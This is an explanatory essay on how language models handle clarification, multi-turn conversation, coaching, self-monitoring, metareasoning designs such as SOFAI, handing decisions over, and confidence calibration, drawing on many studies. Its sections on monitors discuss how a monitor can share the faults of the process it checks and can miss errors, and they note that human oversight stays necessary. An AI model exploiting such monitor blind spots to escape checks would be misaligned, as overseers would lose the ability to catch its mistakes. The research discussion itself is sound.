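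Language models have largely solved the problem of collecting concepts, because they have learned from text how people use almost any word. They can define "stable" and list what physicians usually mean by it, but a model may not classify a particular physician's patients as she would. A direct test is to have both sort the same 20 patients into stable and unstable. If each calls ten stable and they agree on 16 of the 20, that is well above the ten agreements expected by chance (κ = 0.6). The four disagreements are more useful than the score, because she can use them to see what she needs to clarify.

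Missing concepts may be even harder to detect with a language model. The system in the earlier project could detect a missing concept when it found no explanation, but a language model can always produce one. It has to detect when it lacks a concept the physician is using, and request clarification.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the physician types, "Summarise his blood sugar for the hospital." She could mean the readings since he started steroids (probability 0.5), those from the past three months (0.3) or those since last year's emergency (0.2). A wrong summary wastes ten minutes of her time, and answering a question takes her one minute.

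If the software guesses the likeliest reading, it is wrong half the time, so guessing costs five minutes on average. Asking which period she means costs one. In general, a question that settles the matter is worth asking when

(1 − p) × W > Q

where p is the probability of the likeliest reading, W is the cost of a wrong guess and Q is the cost of the question. Here the software should ask unless it is at least 90% sure. The wording of the question matters too.

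| What the software does | Average cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Guesses the likeliest reading | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Asks which of the three periods she means | 1 |
| Asks "Since he started steroids?" and guesses if she says no | 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 3 |
| Asks the same, and asks again if she says no | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Guesses, but states the period at the top, so that a mistake costs only two minutes | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

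In the last row, stating an assumption clearly takes no more time than asking the best question, and it would be the better choice if she could correct a mistake in less than two minutes. So a system that never asks questions can still communicate well. Three buttons might also be quicker than a typed question, since ordinary language is not always the fastest way to settle something.

The software should be more willing to ask when a misunderstanding could do serious harm. If there is a 2% chance of a misunderstanding as bad as losing 500 minutes, guessing loses ten minutes on average, so the software should ask even though it is 98% sure. These calculations also depend on the software's probabilities being roughly right.

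Research on when a system should ask for clarification predates language models. In work from 2000, Eric Horvitz and Tim Paek used expected utility to make that decision for a spoken-language system. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) cites this work and suggests that such methods could guide language models too.

### How often models ask

An earlier study by Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), compared messages written by people and by GPT-3.5. It used 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. At every turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 received the conversation so far and wrote the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the human and machine messages as clarifying, following up, purely acknowledging or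 none of these.

The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these acts. In emotional support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of their messages, compared with 10.8% for the model. People asked for clarification in 3.1% of their messages, and the model never did. The model also seldom used these acts where a person had. Agreement between the model and people was about κ = 0.11 for follow-ups and acknowledgements and almost zero for clarifications, compared with about 0.38 between two people on the emotional support conversations.

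The researchers also looked for the cause by training Mistral 7B, a small open model. Training it on examples of good answers did not affect its agreement with people, but then training it to prefer the answers that raters had scored higher made the agreement worse. In the data for this second stage, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. A rater who sees a single reply will naturally prefer an answer over a question, even if the question would have led to a better answer one turn later.

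Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions made it ask more often, but not when people would have asked. Follow-up questions rose to 42.3% of its messages, about 1.5 times the human rate, and its clarifying questions matched the human ones slightly less often than chance.

Shaikh and colleagues (2025) examined real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users clarified the models' messages three times as often as the models clarified theirs (6% of turns against 2%), and asked nearly 16 times as many follow-up questions. In 45% of their turns, the models supplied more than the user had reasonably asked for. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% in another dataset where a person played the assistant, though the tasks also differed, which may explain part of the gap. Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In the ChatGPT logs, 12% of first turns dealt with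 a misunderstanding, and after such a turn, the next had a 30% chance of dealing with one too.

Shaikh and colleagues built the Rifts benchmark from 1,740 opening messages in the ChatGPT logs. A model scores a point if it asks for clarification or follows up when the user is likely to need it, or if it just answers when the user probably needs neither. Leading models of the time averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They responded correctly in 96% of cases that needed no question but in only 2% of the others. Adding a program that predicted when to ask raised a small Llama model's score to 54%.

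Rifts measures fairly accurately how rarely those models asked for clarification, but it is doubtful that its score reflects how well they communicated. For example, it treats "What causes tailbone pain?" as a message that needs clarification. A short overview of common causes, followed by an invitation to give details, might serve that user better than a question. The benchmark also does not check whether asking led to a better result, which requires following the conversation to its end.

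### One task over several turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested models over whole conversations, using 600 tasks from existing benchmarks, each split into pieces. One task asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the other facts one message at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours (60 ÷ 20). The correct answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour, leaving a gain of 12.

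Fifteen models worked on six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Each model attempted each task ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations. On average, performance fell by 39% when the information arrived in pieces over several messages. When the models received the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

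To find out what had changed, Laban and colleagues looked at the spread of scores on the same task:

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by only 16%, but unreliability more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but their success depended heavily on how the conversation went. They tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and build on their own mistaken answers. Even splitting a task into just two messages caused problems. The two models that reasoned before answering did no better than the rest.

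Repeating the facts helps in part. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with full instructions and 59.1 with split ones. Adding a final message that restated everything raised the split score to 76.6. The user was another language model, which never changed its request and always supplied enough information in the end. Laban and colleagues therefore expect real conversations to go worse, but a real user might notice a wrong assumption and object to it.

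The study won an award at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The award committee discussed the age of the models tested but considered the conclusions still relevant (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*). Later tests by Laban's team support those conclusions. Models from GPT-5 onward still lost an average of 33% accuracy, down from 39% in earlier models, though some lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

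*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. Grok scored highest when it received everything at once but lost more than Luna, so a single-message benchmark would have been a poor guide to which model handles conversation best. The researchers limited replies to 1,000 tokens, and models with more room to reason might do better.

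They also replaced the models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the models write the final answer again. The average gain was only 2.7 points because losses on some tasks offset gains on others. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that involved calling other software but fell by 13 on programming, perhaps because the deleted replies contained useful code. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Laban's team recommends that a user whose conversation has gone wrong have the model summarise all requests and start a new conversation from the summary. That seems safer than deleting everything the model wrote, provided the user checks the summary.

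The problem also appears outside these six tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, a 2026 study of models that look up documents, found that retrieval improved answers but did not remove the loss. It explains that splitting a question can also change which documents the search finds. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Later questions may simply be harder, but a patient who judged GPT-5 by its first answer would still expect too much of the second.

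### Rewarding the whole conversation

If training on single replies teaches models to answer too soon, developers can reward what a reply leads to instead. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, did this with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. For each possible reply, a second language model played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns. The reward was

average over simulated continuations of (task success + engagement − length penalty)

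where another model judged how engaging the conversation was. In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model writes it at once and also strips out punctuation and common words, which nobody asked for. The other possible reply asks about such choices first. A judge who sees only the next message prefers the finished program, but the reward that looks ahead favours the question.

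In simulations, the trained model did 18.5% better on its tasks than the best untrained version, though the absolute gains were small. On hard mathematics problems, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. Those with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those with the original and took 10.4% less time. People took longest with a version that had only been told to ask questions, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same questions.

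The trained model also asked more needless questions. On a separate test, it asked a question in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but it answered directly in only 72% of clear cases, down from 90%. In the physician's example, each useful question saves her four minutes and each needless one wastes one minute. At those rates, the training saves about 1.5 minutes per ambiguous request (0.37 × 4) and loses about 0.2 minutes per clear one (0.18 × 1), so it saves her time overall if more than about 11% of her requests are ambiguous. The original model would be better for a user who nearly always writes precise requests.

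*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for answering correctly and for holding off on an answer while it lacks information. As training progresses, the tasks arrive in more pieces. This raised the score on Laban's split tasks from 62.6% to 75.1%, which suggests that part of the weakness comes from training and that developers can correct it.

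### Human and AI coaches

A person learning new software from a coach needs more than correct sentences. In *DIGITAL COACH*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 experts teaching 20 novices to use programs such as Excel and the 3D design tool Blender. The dataset, DigitalCoach, contains 72 sessions and 28.1 hours of screen recordings. They then gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same situations and had each write the coach's next remark.

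All six models gave direct instructions in more than 45% of their remarks, compared with 30% for the human coaches, and explanations in less than 12%, compared with 20%. Describing the coaching methods to the models and asking them to choose the best one changed little. The models also made poor use of what was on the screen. Gemini 3.1 Pro's remarks scored 41.4 out of 100 for similarity to the human ones when it had the images, 41.9 without them, and 30.0 when it had only the images.

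Even so, experts rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's individual remarks about as relevant and correct as the human coaches'. The weakness showed only when a model coached someone in real time. Ten new learners worked with the faster Gemini 3 Flash in 36 sessions and did a similar task alone before and after each lesson.

| | Human coach | AI coach |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the learner finished the lesson | 72 of 72 | 9 of 36 |
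| Average progress on the task before | 33.5% | 13.3% |
| Average progress on the task after | 88.2% | 45.0% |
| Gain in percentage points | 54.8 | 31.7 |

The learners with the AI coach improved, but one had to say "I'm done" before it would move on. It told another to click a button that did not exist, then repeated the instruction. The researchers counted 294 such breakdowns. In 122 the model misread the screen, in 93 it repeated itself instead of finding out what was wrong, and in 79 it did not explain well enough where to find something. Repetition is a failure of repair in Clark and Brennan's sense, because the coach should have recognized from the learner's confusion that its last instruction had not worked.

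The comparison put the AI at a disadvantage because human coaches could draw on the learner's screen or take control of it, and the model could do neither. The model's learners also started from a lower level, and the study tested only one fast model live. Clearer pointing might have prevented the 79 failures to locate something, but not most of the other failures. Learners gained more in sessions where the coach diagnosed more errors (r = 0.69). This correlation pools human and AI sessions, so it may partly reflect other ways in which the human coaches were better.

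### Misplaced trust

Some critics object that people will trust a system more than they should if it converses like a person. People take "I see" from a colleague as evidence that she has understood, because she would normally ask if she had not. A language model can produce the same words without checking that it has understood. In the 2025 study, Shaikh and colleagues found that models used acknowledgements too freely and gave users a false sense of being understood, even though users often had to correct the models. Chen and colleagues warn that novices are especially likely to trust a coach because they cannot judge its instructions.

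Better conversation could lead users to check a system's answers less, because a system that asks sensible questions seems attentive. Wu and colleagues measured satisfaction, time and how good participants thought their documents were, but not whether participants noticed the assistant's mistakes. The higher satisfaction might come partly from the assistant's pleasant manner. Shaikh and colleagues point out that questions may also lead users to reveal private matters they had not meant to share, so a system should ask only for what the task requires.

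The objection is a good reason to remove remarks that suggest understanding without demonstrating it, but a weaker reason to avoid clarifying questions. If a system guesses silently, its user can be misled just as easily and has less chance to notice. Clarifying questions are also compatible with Shneiderman's preference for tools over teammates, because a tool can ask which period a summary should cover without apologising, expressing sympathy or speaking of itself as a colleague.

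The physician's software could replace "Understood" with "I will stop warning you about courses of up to 21 days if the record shows a blood sugar reading every day." She would then see that 21 days is not what she meant by "short". The reply is useful only if the software follows the rule it states, which the clinic can check by running the rule on old prescriptions. Researchers could test the effect of tone separately by giving two groups the same questions and answers, worded plainly for one group and in a warm, personal way for the other, and counting the wrong answers each group accepts.

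## How a system can monitor its own decisions

Suppose the physician's software is about to give no warning about a steroid prescription because the patient's last blood sugar reading, taken two years ago, was normal. The software could detect that its decision depends on an outdated reading and request a new one. This is self-reflection, which psychologists call metacognition, and it is the last of the four requirements.

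### Two levels

The standard account of self-monitoring comes from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, distinguish an object level, which does the task, from a meta level, which keeps a model of the object level. The object level has no model of the meta level. In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta level. In control, it flows the other way and starts, continues or stops an activity. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking.

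Self-reflection needs both parts, as three versions of the physician's software show.

| What the software does | Monitoring | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Detects that the reading is old and asks for a new one | Yes | Yes |
| Records in a log that the reading is old, then stays silent anyway | Yes | No |
| Repeats its analysis for every tenth prescription, whatever the record contains | No | Yes |

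Nelson and Narens call a mechanism that has information but no control "spylike". Many systems that display a confidence score but don't use it to change what they do fit this description.

Monitoring can steer behaviour even when it is inaccurate. In one of Nelson and Narens's experiments, people studied each item until they were sure they would remember it, but recalled only 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens suggest that people sometimes judge their learning by what is still in short-term memory, and their preliminary results indicated that a short delay makes the judgement more accurate. Monitoring can also be fast. People can often tell whether they know the answer to a quiz question before they recall it, so a useful check may take less time than answering.

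Nothing in this account requires consciousness. In one AI design described below, a 15-line procedure chooses between two ways of solving a problem.

Self-reflection also differs from longer reasoning. A model that writes 2,000 words about every question, even "What is 2 + 2?", reasons at length without adjusting its effort to the question. A self-monitoring system might write less because it can detect when it has done enough.

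The hospital could run an outside monitor, a program that reads the software's reasoning and blocks dangerous advice, but the software would still make its decisions in the same way. If the program instead sent its findings back and the software revised its decision, the two together would form a self-monitoring system. Whether a monitor is outside the system therefore depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary.

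### The value of another step

A system that can control its own thinking needs a rule for when to stop. Rational metareasoning supplies one by treating each step of thought as an action with benefits and costs. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises the version that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed in a book:

value of a computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the time it takes

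The system keeps taking the reasoning step with the highest value until no step has a positive value, then acts on the best option it has found. Further reasoning has no value if it cannot change the decision. For example, if a hospital requires a warning for a patient regardless of what the analysis finds, the software should give the warning without analysing further.

Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points and a wrong one nothing. The system could answer now, think longer or ask a person. (The numbers are invented.)

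| Option | Chance of a right answer | Expected points | Cost | Points after cost | Net gain over answering now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.70 | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Think longer | 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask a person | 0.95 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 1.0 |

Asking a person is best here, but the best choice depends on the stakes. If a right answer is worth v points, thinking longer adds 0.10v points on average and subtracts 0.5, so it is worthwhile when v is above 5. Asking a person adds a further 0.15v and subtracts a further 1.0, so it is better still when v is above about 6.7. Even if the chances of being right stay the same, the system should therefore answer a trivial question at once, think longer about a moderately important one and hand an important one to a person. The rule for when to ask a clarifying question applies the same reasoning to one kind of step.

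### The cost of the calculation

The table assumes the system already knows that thinking longer will raise its chances to 0.80. In practice, it would have to predict the result of reasoning it has not yet done. It would also have to compare sequences of steps, and with ten possible steps at each stage, there are 100,000 five-step sequences. If these calculations took away more than one point, they would outweigh anything the system could gain by choosing well.

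Designers therefore use approximations. A common one, the single-step assumption, values the next step as if the system had to act immediately afterwards. This can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose that after thinking longer, the system is 95% sure of its answer in 60% of cases and only 57.5% sure in the rest, which averages 80%. If it then asked a person only in the doubtful cases, it would be right 95% of the time. The average cost would be 0.5 for thinking plus 0.4 × 1.5 for asking, or 1.1, leaving a net gain of 1.4. But under the single-step assumption, the system values thinking at 0.5 and asking at 1.0, so it asks a person every time.

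Russell and Wefald acknowledge in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that the single-step assumption does not hold in general, but they used it in a program for the board game Othello that chose the search steps with the highest estimated value. The program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method for looking ahead in games, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, so the advantage came from how the first program chose its search steps.

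A system can also learn from experience which reasoning steps tend to be worthwhile. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) tested such a method on deciding when to stop, dividing effort between options, and planning. It performed nearly optimally on all three, and it remained useful in a simulated emergency even after they accounted for the computation that the metareasoning itself required.

### Fast and slow solvers

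SOFAI, short for "Slow and Fast AI", is a design by researchers at IBM and several universities. It takes its inspiration from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. A fast solver proposes an answer from past experience, a slow solver reasons about the problem, and a metacognitive module decides whether the slow one should run. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, tested it on finding a path across a grid, where the module works as follows:

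1. The fast solver proposes a move and states its confidence.
2. The module compares this confidence with the share of the solver's past moves that broke no rule, and takes the lower figure as its trust in the solver.
3. If trust is above a set level and the journey is going about as well as usual, the module accepts the move.
4. Otherwise, it checks whether there is time to run the slow solver.
5. If there is, it usually runs the slow solver only if the expected improvement justifies the time.

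The early steps take little computation, so the module makes the more demanding comparison only when something looks wrong. Between journeys, it replays old ones using only the slow solver and adjusts its later choices if the slow solver would have done better.

Each move cost 4 points, each broken rule cost 50, and reaching the goal earned 10. The researchers ran 500 journeys on each of ten grids. These are the averages with a fast solver that moved at random a quarter of the time and otherwise chose the move that had worked best before:

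| | Time per journey (milliseconds) | Score | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 1.3 | −452.6 | 12.2 |
| Slow solver alone | 235.8 | −208.1 | 11.5 |
| SOFAI | 69.6 | −121.5 | 9.4 |

SOFAI scored better than the slow solver and took less than a third of the time. One likely reason is that its fast solver could learn from moves the slow solver had worked out. An earlier paper, *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), found that SOFAI relied mostly on the slow solver at first but used the fast one more often after about 450 journeys. When Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues raised the module's aversion to risk from the lowest setting to the highest, SOFAI used the slow solver for 34% of moves instead of 22%, and broken rules per journey fell from 1.75 to 0.94.

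SOFAI's advantage in decision quality, shown in the table, did not hold in further runs with three forbidden moves instead of four. The slow solver alone scored −40.3, while SOFAI with the same settings scored −104.1 in less than half the time. SOFAI matched the slow solver's score only when its fast solver never moved at random. The results support the claim that a metacognitive module can save time, but whether it also improves decisions depends on the problem and the solvers.

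*Dual Process Motion Planning* (2026) has since applied the same structure to planning robots' movements. In Brodsky's *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, an article published by IBM, Francesca Rossi, one of SOFAI's designers, also argues that keeping the module separate lets an organisation change the standards for judging answers without retraining the solvers. A hospital could, for example, raise the required level of trust for patients with a recent emergency. The article gives no evidence that this works in practice, but it would give the people responsible for the patients control over part of the system's self-reflection.

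### Abstaining and handing over

A system that abstains gives no answer when it is too uncertain, and a system that hands over passes the case to someone or something else. The difference matters for the physician because her software also shows nothing when it finds nothing wrong, so it has to notify her when it abstains.

In the earlier example, asking a person who is right 95% of the time is worthwhile if (0.95 − p) × 10 is greater than 1.5, where p is the system's chance of being right. The system should therefore hand over whenever p is below 0.80. But the cases it finds difficult may be difficult for people too. If p is 0.70 and the person is right only 75% of the time in such cases, the improved accuracy adds 0.5 points, but asking subtracts 1.5. A hospital that sets the threshold by its physicians' average accuracy would therefore interrupt them too often.

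A system can also hand uncertain decisions to a larger model. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) describes ReDAct, in which a small language model acts until its uncertainty passes a threshold, then hands over to a large one. ReDAct matched the large model's performance on two sets of simulated tasks while handing over about 15% of decisions. If people received these decisions instead, even that share could be a burden. A pathologist whose software interprets 500 reports a day would receive 75 of them.

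Bailo's own experiments use the video game Doom, where small, fast models choose commands such as attacking or opening a door. Across 600 of these choices, a large model took over the 30% where a small model was least confident. This worked better than handing over a random 30%, and the advantage tended to be greater for small models whose confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

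In the model with the sharpest separation, confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 89% of the time. When both answers came from the same kind of situation, such as a fight or a closed door, the figure was 52%, barely better than chance. The model's confidence therefore showed which kinds of situation it handled badly, but did little to identify the wrong answers within each kind. That is enough to decide which kinds of case to hand over, but a physician who saw the confidence score next to a single warning could easily read too much into it.

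A language model can also respond to doubt by reasoning for longer. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), fast reasoning may miss important steps and slow reasoning can waste time on unnecessary ones, so developers are trying to combine the two. The Doom experiments show that always reasoning for longer is risky. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.6 agreed with the game's rule-based expert in 69% of choices, up from 58%. Gemma 4's agreement fell from 57% to 50%, largely because it hit the 4,000-token limit before giving an answer on 199 of the 600 questions. A model that monitored its progress could have stopped in time and given its best answer so far.

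Handing a decision to the large model was also harder in live play, because the game continued while the model ran. A response that took 12 seconds used up 12 seconds of play. Bailo therefore also called the large model when there were signs of poor progress, such as standing still or repeating a command. This helped the small models explore more of the map, but none of the versions reached the exit in 33 games.

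### Wise machines

The designs so far assume that someone can quantify a right answer. In the opinion article *Imagining and building wise machines*, psychologists and AI researchers Johnson, Karimi and colleagues consider problems where nobody can, because the values at stake share no common scale, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the situation is unprecedented. They argue that people handle such problems with wisdom, and that metacognition is central to wisdom.

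Johnson and colleagues begin with the many rules of thumb, stories and formal methods that people use to find solutions. These often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". People therefore need ways to get the information a strategy requires, choose between strategies and check that the result makes sense. Johnson and colleagues believe AI systems are much weaker at this than at producing solutions. They expect that improving it would make AI more robust in new situations, easier to understand, better at cooperating and safer.

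They consider perspectival metacognition the most neglected part. It means managing and combining different points of view, including one's own. They imagine a leading cardiologist who realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether his experience applies to this case and adopts his view. Checking a sum is also metacognition, but a sum has one right answer, whereas in the steroid case the physician may give most weight to the patient's pain, a nurse to the difficulty of monitoring him at weekends and the patient to getting back to work. Software with this ability would detect that its analysis covers only blood sugar and would ask about the other concerns.

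Johnson and colleagues point out that developers usually reward a model for its outputs, so it may learn to imitate wise decisions without learning how to reach them. They suggest training a model to recognise when it should be humble before training it to act humbly, or rewarding it only when both its strategy and its answer are right. They would test the trained model by giving it new social dilemmas and having people rate its reasoning.

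Their case for metacognition is plausible but rests mainly on an analogy with people, and they have no wise machine to test. The link to safety is the least certain. They cite evidence that people who reason wisely cooperate more, but a machine could monitor its reasoning well while pursuing a harmful goal. They acknowledge that most accounts of wisdom also include concern for others, and they leave open whether people could misuse wise AI. The benefit for explainability is also uncertain because, as they concede, people's reports of their own thinking may be plausible stories rather than observations. Raters may also reward text that merely sounds humble, much as language-model judges once praised explanations that taught people nothing.

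The point about conflicting values holds despite these doubts. A calculation of expected gain cannot reveal that its own scoring leaves something out. In the clinic, the software would have to treat the physician's disagreement as possible evidence of a flaw in the scoring as well as in the answer.

### Shared faults

A monitor may have the same faults as the process it monitors. Suppose a system makes 200 mistakes and its monitor normally catches 80% of mistakes, which would leave 40 undetected. If half of the mistakes come from a false belief that the monitor shares, it catches none of those and 80 of the other 100, which leaves 120 undetected.

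The Doom experiments contain two examples. Most of the small models collected items too readily. When they chose the wrong command, they chose to collect something 1.6 to 1.8 times as often as chance would predict. The large models that took over from them had the same tendency, at 1.8 and 1.7 times chance. Reasoning reduced the figure to 1.4 in one model but only to 1.6 in the other. In live play, the large model also mistook ordinary doors for locked ones because the written description of the game did not distinguish them, so reflecting on that description could not have corrected the mistake.

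This objection limits what self-reflection can achieve, but the monitor in the invented example still removes 80 mistakes. Designers can also give the monitor information that the solver lacks. SOFAI does this by comparing the fast solver's confidence with how well it has performed in the past, so the module soon stops relying on a solver that is always confident but often breaks rules. The physician's software could similarly compare its past warnings with what later happened to the patients.

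### The regress

If every decision needs a monitor, the monitor's decisions seem to need one too, and so on without end. Rational metareasoning has the same problem, because a system that calculates whether to think could first calculate whether that calculation is worthwhile.

The regress stops when adding another level loses more than it gains. Suppose a second monitor lowers the score by 0.1 points per decision but improves the first monitor's choice in 5% of cases, by one point each time. The average gain is 0.05 points, so the system scores higher without the second monitor. The top level can then be a fixed rule that the system applies without reflecting on it. SOFAI works this way. Its module reviews its own choices between journeys and adjusts them using a formula that never changes.

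In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian argue that no real system can be perfectly rational, and they propose bounded optimality instead. A program meets this standard if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. The standard applies to overall performance, so the program doesn't have to justify each step of its reasoning. Proving that a complex system meets it may be out of reach, but developers can still compare two monitoring rules by their results. Judging by results also requires someone outside the system to evaluate the top level of monitoring, so self-reflection reduces the need for human oversight but cannot replace it.

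### A separate checker

If a monitor can share the system's faults, a developer might do better to check the system's answers with something entirely different. The best evidence comes from a version of SOFAI for language models. In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) used a small language model as the fast solver and a small reasoning model as the slow one. The metacognitive module checked each answer, returned feedback on any errors and let the fast model try again up to 15 times before calling the slow one.

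One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. On networks of 25 points, the combined system solved 42% of the problems, compared with 2% for the reasoning model alone. The other task was to repair faulty programs. The combined system repaired 70% of the Python programs and 73% of the C++ programs, compared with 37% and 40%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the reasoning model was faster or slower than the fast model with feedback.

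For the networks, the monitor in these experiments counted the connections whose two ends had the same colour. For the programs, it ran hidden tests and reported one that had failed. It did not rely on either model's opinion of its work. The reasoning model, working alone, received no such feedback. The comparison therefore shows the value of a reliable checker and repeated attempts, but provides little evidence that a language model can judge its own answers.

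Khandelwal and colleagues also found that the fast model's failed attempts helped the reasoning model repair programs but made it worse at colouring networks. They suspect that a faulty program needs only a local correction, whereas a faulty colouring may need to be redone from scratch. A good monitor would therefore also have to determine whether earlier work is worth keeping.

Developers should use a reliable test where one exists, and it matters little to the user whether the test is part of the system. But no such test exists for whether a patient in acute pain should take steroids. A separate checker also has only the information it is given. A drug database can confirm that steroids raise blood sugar, but only the software's own processing can show that it nearly made the opposite decision, or that one old reading determined the result.

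## How well language models judge their own answers

When a language model gives its confidence in an answer, the physician learns how close the decision was, which she can't learn from a drug database. Whether she can rely on that confidence depends on its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and even a perfectly calibrated model can have none.

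### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two models each answer 100 of the physician's questions and get 80 right. Model A gives 80% confidence for every answer, while Model B's confidence varies.

| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| B | 90% | 75 | 5 | 93.75% |
| B | 50% | 5 | 15 | 25% |

Researchers often measure calibration by the expected calibration error. They group the answers by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Model A has an error of zero. For Model B it is

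0.8 × |0.90 − 0.9375| + 0.2 × |0.50 − 0.25| = 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08

AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting a tie as half. Every pair is a tie for Model A, so it scores 0.5, which is chance. Model B has 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 75 × 15 = 1,125 of them, and 450 are ties, so the score is (1,125 + 225) / 1,600 ≈ 0.84.

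If the physician has time to check 20 answers, she should prefer Model B. Its 20 low-confidence answers contain 15 of its 20 mistakes, whereas 20 random answers from Model A would contain about four.

Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. A developer who knows how often Model B is right at each confidence level can change the displayed 90% to 94% and 50% to 25%, which removes nearly all the calibration error as long as new questions resemble the old ones. Changing Model A's percentages in this way would not help identify its mistakes. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, note that better discrimination typically requires changes to a model's design or training.

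Steyvers and Peters (2025) warn in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that AUROC depends partly on how good a model is at the task, so a higher score does not prove better self-monitoring. AUROC can also hide a failure within one kind of case, as it did in the Doom experiments.

### Three ways to obtain confidence

Researchers can infer a model's confidence from how it behaves, or they can ask for it.

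- Token probabilities: a model that chooses between "warn" and "don't warn" gives each option a probability, and researchers use the probability of the chosen one. For open questions, they let the model answer, ask it whether the answer is true or false, and use the probability of "true".
- Agreement among samples: researchers ask the same question ten times with some randomness. If eight answers agree, they count the confidence as 80%.
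- Stated confidence: the model writes a percentage or a phrase such as "I'm not sure".

A physician using a chat window usually sees only the model's stated confidence. According to Steyvers and Peters, studies have consistently found that token probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. A model can therefore have useful information about its likely mistakes that the user never sees. Measuring agreement among samples takes ten runs, and it misses errors when the model has firmly learned something false, because the model will give the same wrong answer all ten times.

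Steyvers and Peters report results for two older models. GPT-3.5's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions had an AUROC of 0.778 and a calibration error of 0.115, and the model was overconfident. After training to state its confidence on trivia questions, GPT-4.1 mini had an AUROC of 0.83 and a calibration error of 0.07. Because the models and questions differ, these results are not a fair comparison of token probabilities and stated confidence.

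Training improves models' calibration and discrimination, and the improvement partly carries over to new subjects. But models that had learned to rate single answers were no better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to get right. They may have learned to produce confidence scores rather than to recognize the limits of their knowledge. In people, feedback can improve calibration, but Steyvers and Peters know of no evidence that it improves discrimination.

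### Hedges in ordinary answers

Most users never ask a model for its confidence as a percentage, so they have to rely on its wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested what that wording reveals. In May 2026 they gave five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, each in a full and a shortened version. One question was which tribe Geronimo led, and the shortened version referred to him only as "this chief".

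The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer on 33.7% of the shortened questions. They attempted the rest and got 52.0% of those wrong, compared with 39.1% of the full questions they attempted. They stated an assumption or pointed out that something was missing in only 5.7% of their attempts at shortened questions.

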